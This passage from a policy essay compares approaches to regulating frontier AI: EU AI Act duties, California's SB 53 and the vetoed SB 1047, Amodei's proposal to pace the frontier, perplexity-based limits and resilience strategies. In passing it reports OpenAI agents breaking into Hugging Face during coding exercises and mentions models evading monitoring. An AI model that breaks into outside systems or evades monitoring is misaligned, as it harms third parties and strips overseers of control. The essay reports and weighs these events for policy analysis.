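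Sector law works well when a system belongs to a sector. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing coding exercises inside OpenAI, where regulators of hospitals, banks and schools had no authority. Laws against hacking did apply, but they mainly punish deliberate break-ins, and only after they happen. Mueller may also be right that every component of AI is familiar, but the combination could still raise new problems, as it did when uranium, steel and explosives were used to build an atomic bomb.

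### Rules on models and developers

The Commission drafted the AI Act around a list of uses before ChatGPT appeared, and models with no fixed purpose did not fit that list. Lawmakers therefore added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once a model's training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), which 10,000 chips would complete in about 12 days if each performed 10¹⁵ a second. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally capable.

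Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any systemic risks. They also have to report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of serious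 dangers. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

The table applies these rules to three cases from earlier sections.

| Rule | Hospital sepsis tool | Drug software that proposed toxic molecules | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules (uses) | Covered, once the duties begin | Not covered | Not covered |
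| EU systemic-risk duties (models) | Not covered | Not covered | Probably covered, unless an exemption applies |
| SB 53 (developers) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, though perhaps not as a reportable incident |

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but one of the models behind them also powered the company's products, so lawyers could argue for or against the exemption. Under SB 53, OpenAI's plan and its summaries should cover the risks from agents like these. But the company may not have had to report the break-in itself, which hurt nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. If a law requires reports only after injuries, some of the most useful warnings will go unreported.

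None of these rules covers the drug-discovery software, because the model and the company were both small and drug research is not on the high-risk list. Making the molecules as weapons would break chemical weapons laws, which supports Benthall's view that the weapon is sometimes a better target for regulation than the AI.

### Newsom's veto

California's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused a disaster.

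Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He feared that it would burden the state's companies and slow innovation. He also objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous or more so, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

The drug software shows that Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous. But a law can be worth having even if it misses some dangers, just as a speed limit for trucks can save lives even though motorcycles crash too. Newsom suggested that the bill might give people a false sense of security, but that would justify a veto only if having a law about large models made officials likely to neglect small ones.

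His later decisions also suggest that the gap in coverage was not his main concern. He asked a group of academics for advice, and in their June 2025 report they favored openness, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Three months later he signed SB 53, which still uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and is no better at catching small, specialized models. It dropped the most demanding duties, including the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits.

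Another problem is that some of the world's most capable models may now fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although SB 53 also counts the computing used for later rounds of training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, and many took far less. The European threshold is more likely to cover such models. Lowering the thresholds would help for a while, but it would also cover older and weaker models that took as much computing to train.

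### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules for the pace of AI development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, outlined a law. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how people build AI, so he does not think the probability of disaster is fixed. He opposes stopping development altogether, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

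According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block both a release and further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
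- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until safety and security had improved to match.

Much of this is still case-by-case assessment, but done earlier, with testers examining each model before it has any customers. The waiting period is different because it would apply even to a model that had passed every test. It makes sense only if the danger comes partly from how fast AI helps to build better AI.

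Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day version of the wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

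Häggström supposes, optimistically, that once AI starts improving itself, it would need six more generations of Claude to become extremely powerful. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540. The actual delay would be shorter, because older models and human researchers could keep working during each wait.

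The plan has few supporters so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for it outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest in AI legislation once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist it.

### Limits based on perplexity

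To limit the frontier as a whole, companies or governments need some way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. An LLM reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

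perplexity = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

Pachocki published this measurement for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, using internal code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Perplexity therefore used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

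Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and to stay within each limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the limits rise only when safeguards have improved. But somebody independent would have to check that they have, and Pachocki does not name anyone.

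Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss reflects only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the examples. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

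Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to cause misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Pachocki also asked for other measurements and named progress outside pretraining as a weakness of his own proposal, so the two companies' positions are closer than they may seem.

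*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, though they might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it ended or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because it would gain some time and give companies a standard to improve.

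It is uncertain how much time a limit would gain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with published weights. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as the best scores for such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The top score among the leading companies' models has been rising by 14 points a year, so if the same ratio held for them, a limit would still allow about 7 points a year. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if companies under a limit put all their effort into other methods.

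A perplexity limit is an almost pure example of the aggregate framing, since nobody has to consider what a model will do or for whom. It also has the weakness of any single scale of ability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that the share of AI development done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

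### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this whole family of policies, which they compare to nuclear nonproliferation because it tries to keep a dangerous technology in few hands. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands means preventing everyone else from building or obtaining it.
2. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of reaching any given ability keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more intrusive.
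3. If only a few companies may supply AI, much of society will depend on the same few models and share their flaws.
4. If the restrictions fail, a society that relied on them will be poorly prepared.
5. Governments should therefore spend their effort on making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor stronger computer security, incident reporting, more technical experts in government and competition among developers. They expect these measures to help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

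The events of 2026 lend some support to advocates of resilience. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a company can now reach the frontier with less computing power than lawmakers expected, which makes restrictions harder to enforce. The Hugging Face attack also went much as these advocates would predict. The company detected the intruders itself and analyzed the attack with a model whose weights were public. A ban on releasing such weights would have deprived the defenders of that tool, although it would also have kept the model from some attackers.

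But Hugging Face survived the attack and could learn from it. Resilience depends on a society recovering from its mistakes, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover or permanently takes control away from people. Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital might need years to replace old software, while progress in pretraining appears, from the loss figures, to have sped up sevenfold within months.

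### The cost of being wrong

Each policy relies on an assumption that could turn out to be false.

| Policy | What it assumes | The cost if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses | Lawmakers can list the dangerous uses in advance | Nobody examines a dangerous agent that has no listed use |
| Rules based on the size of models | Computing is a good guide to danger | Cheap, dangerous models escape, while harmless ones bear the burden |
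| Slowing the frontier | Rivals slow down too, and companies use the time for safety | Benefits arrive later, and less careful developers catch up |
| Resilience without restrictions | People can recover from the worst failures | Humanity gets no second attempt |

Some of these mistakes are much easier to correct than others. If a list of high-risk uses leaves one out, people will probably notice the harm and lawmakers can add the missing use. An unnecessary 90-day wait would also do fairly little harm. Amodei's version restricts only using a new model to improve the next one, so a hospital could keep using the new model in the meantime. An unnecessary halt lasting many years would do far more harm, because the medicines it delayed would come too late for people who had already died.

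Extinction is the one mistake nobody could correct, which is the best reason to accept some sacrifices to avoid it. But restrictions can also do lasting damage. If a licensing system left two or three companies in control of the most powerful technology in the world, they would have the money to defend that system, and voters who wanted to repeal it might no longer be able to.
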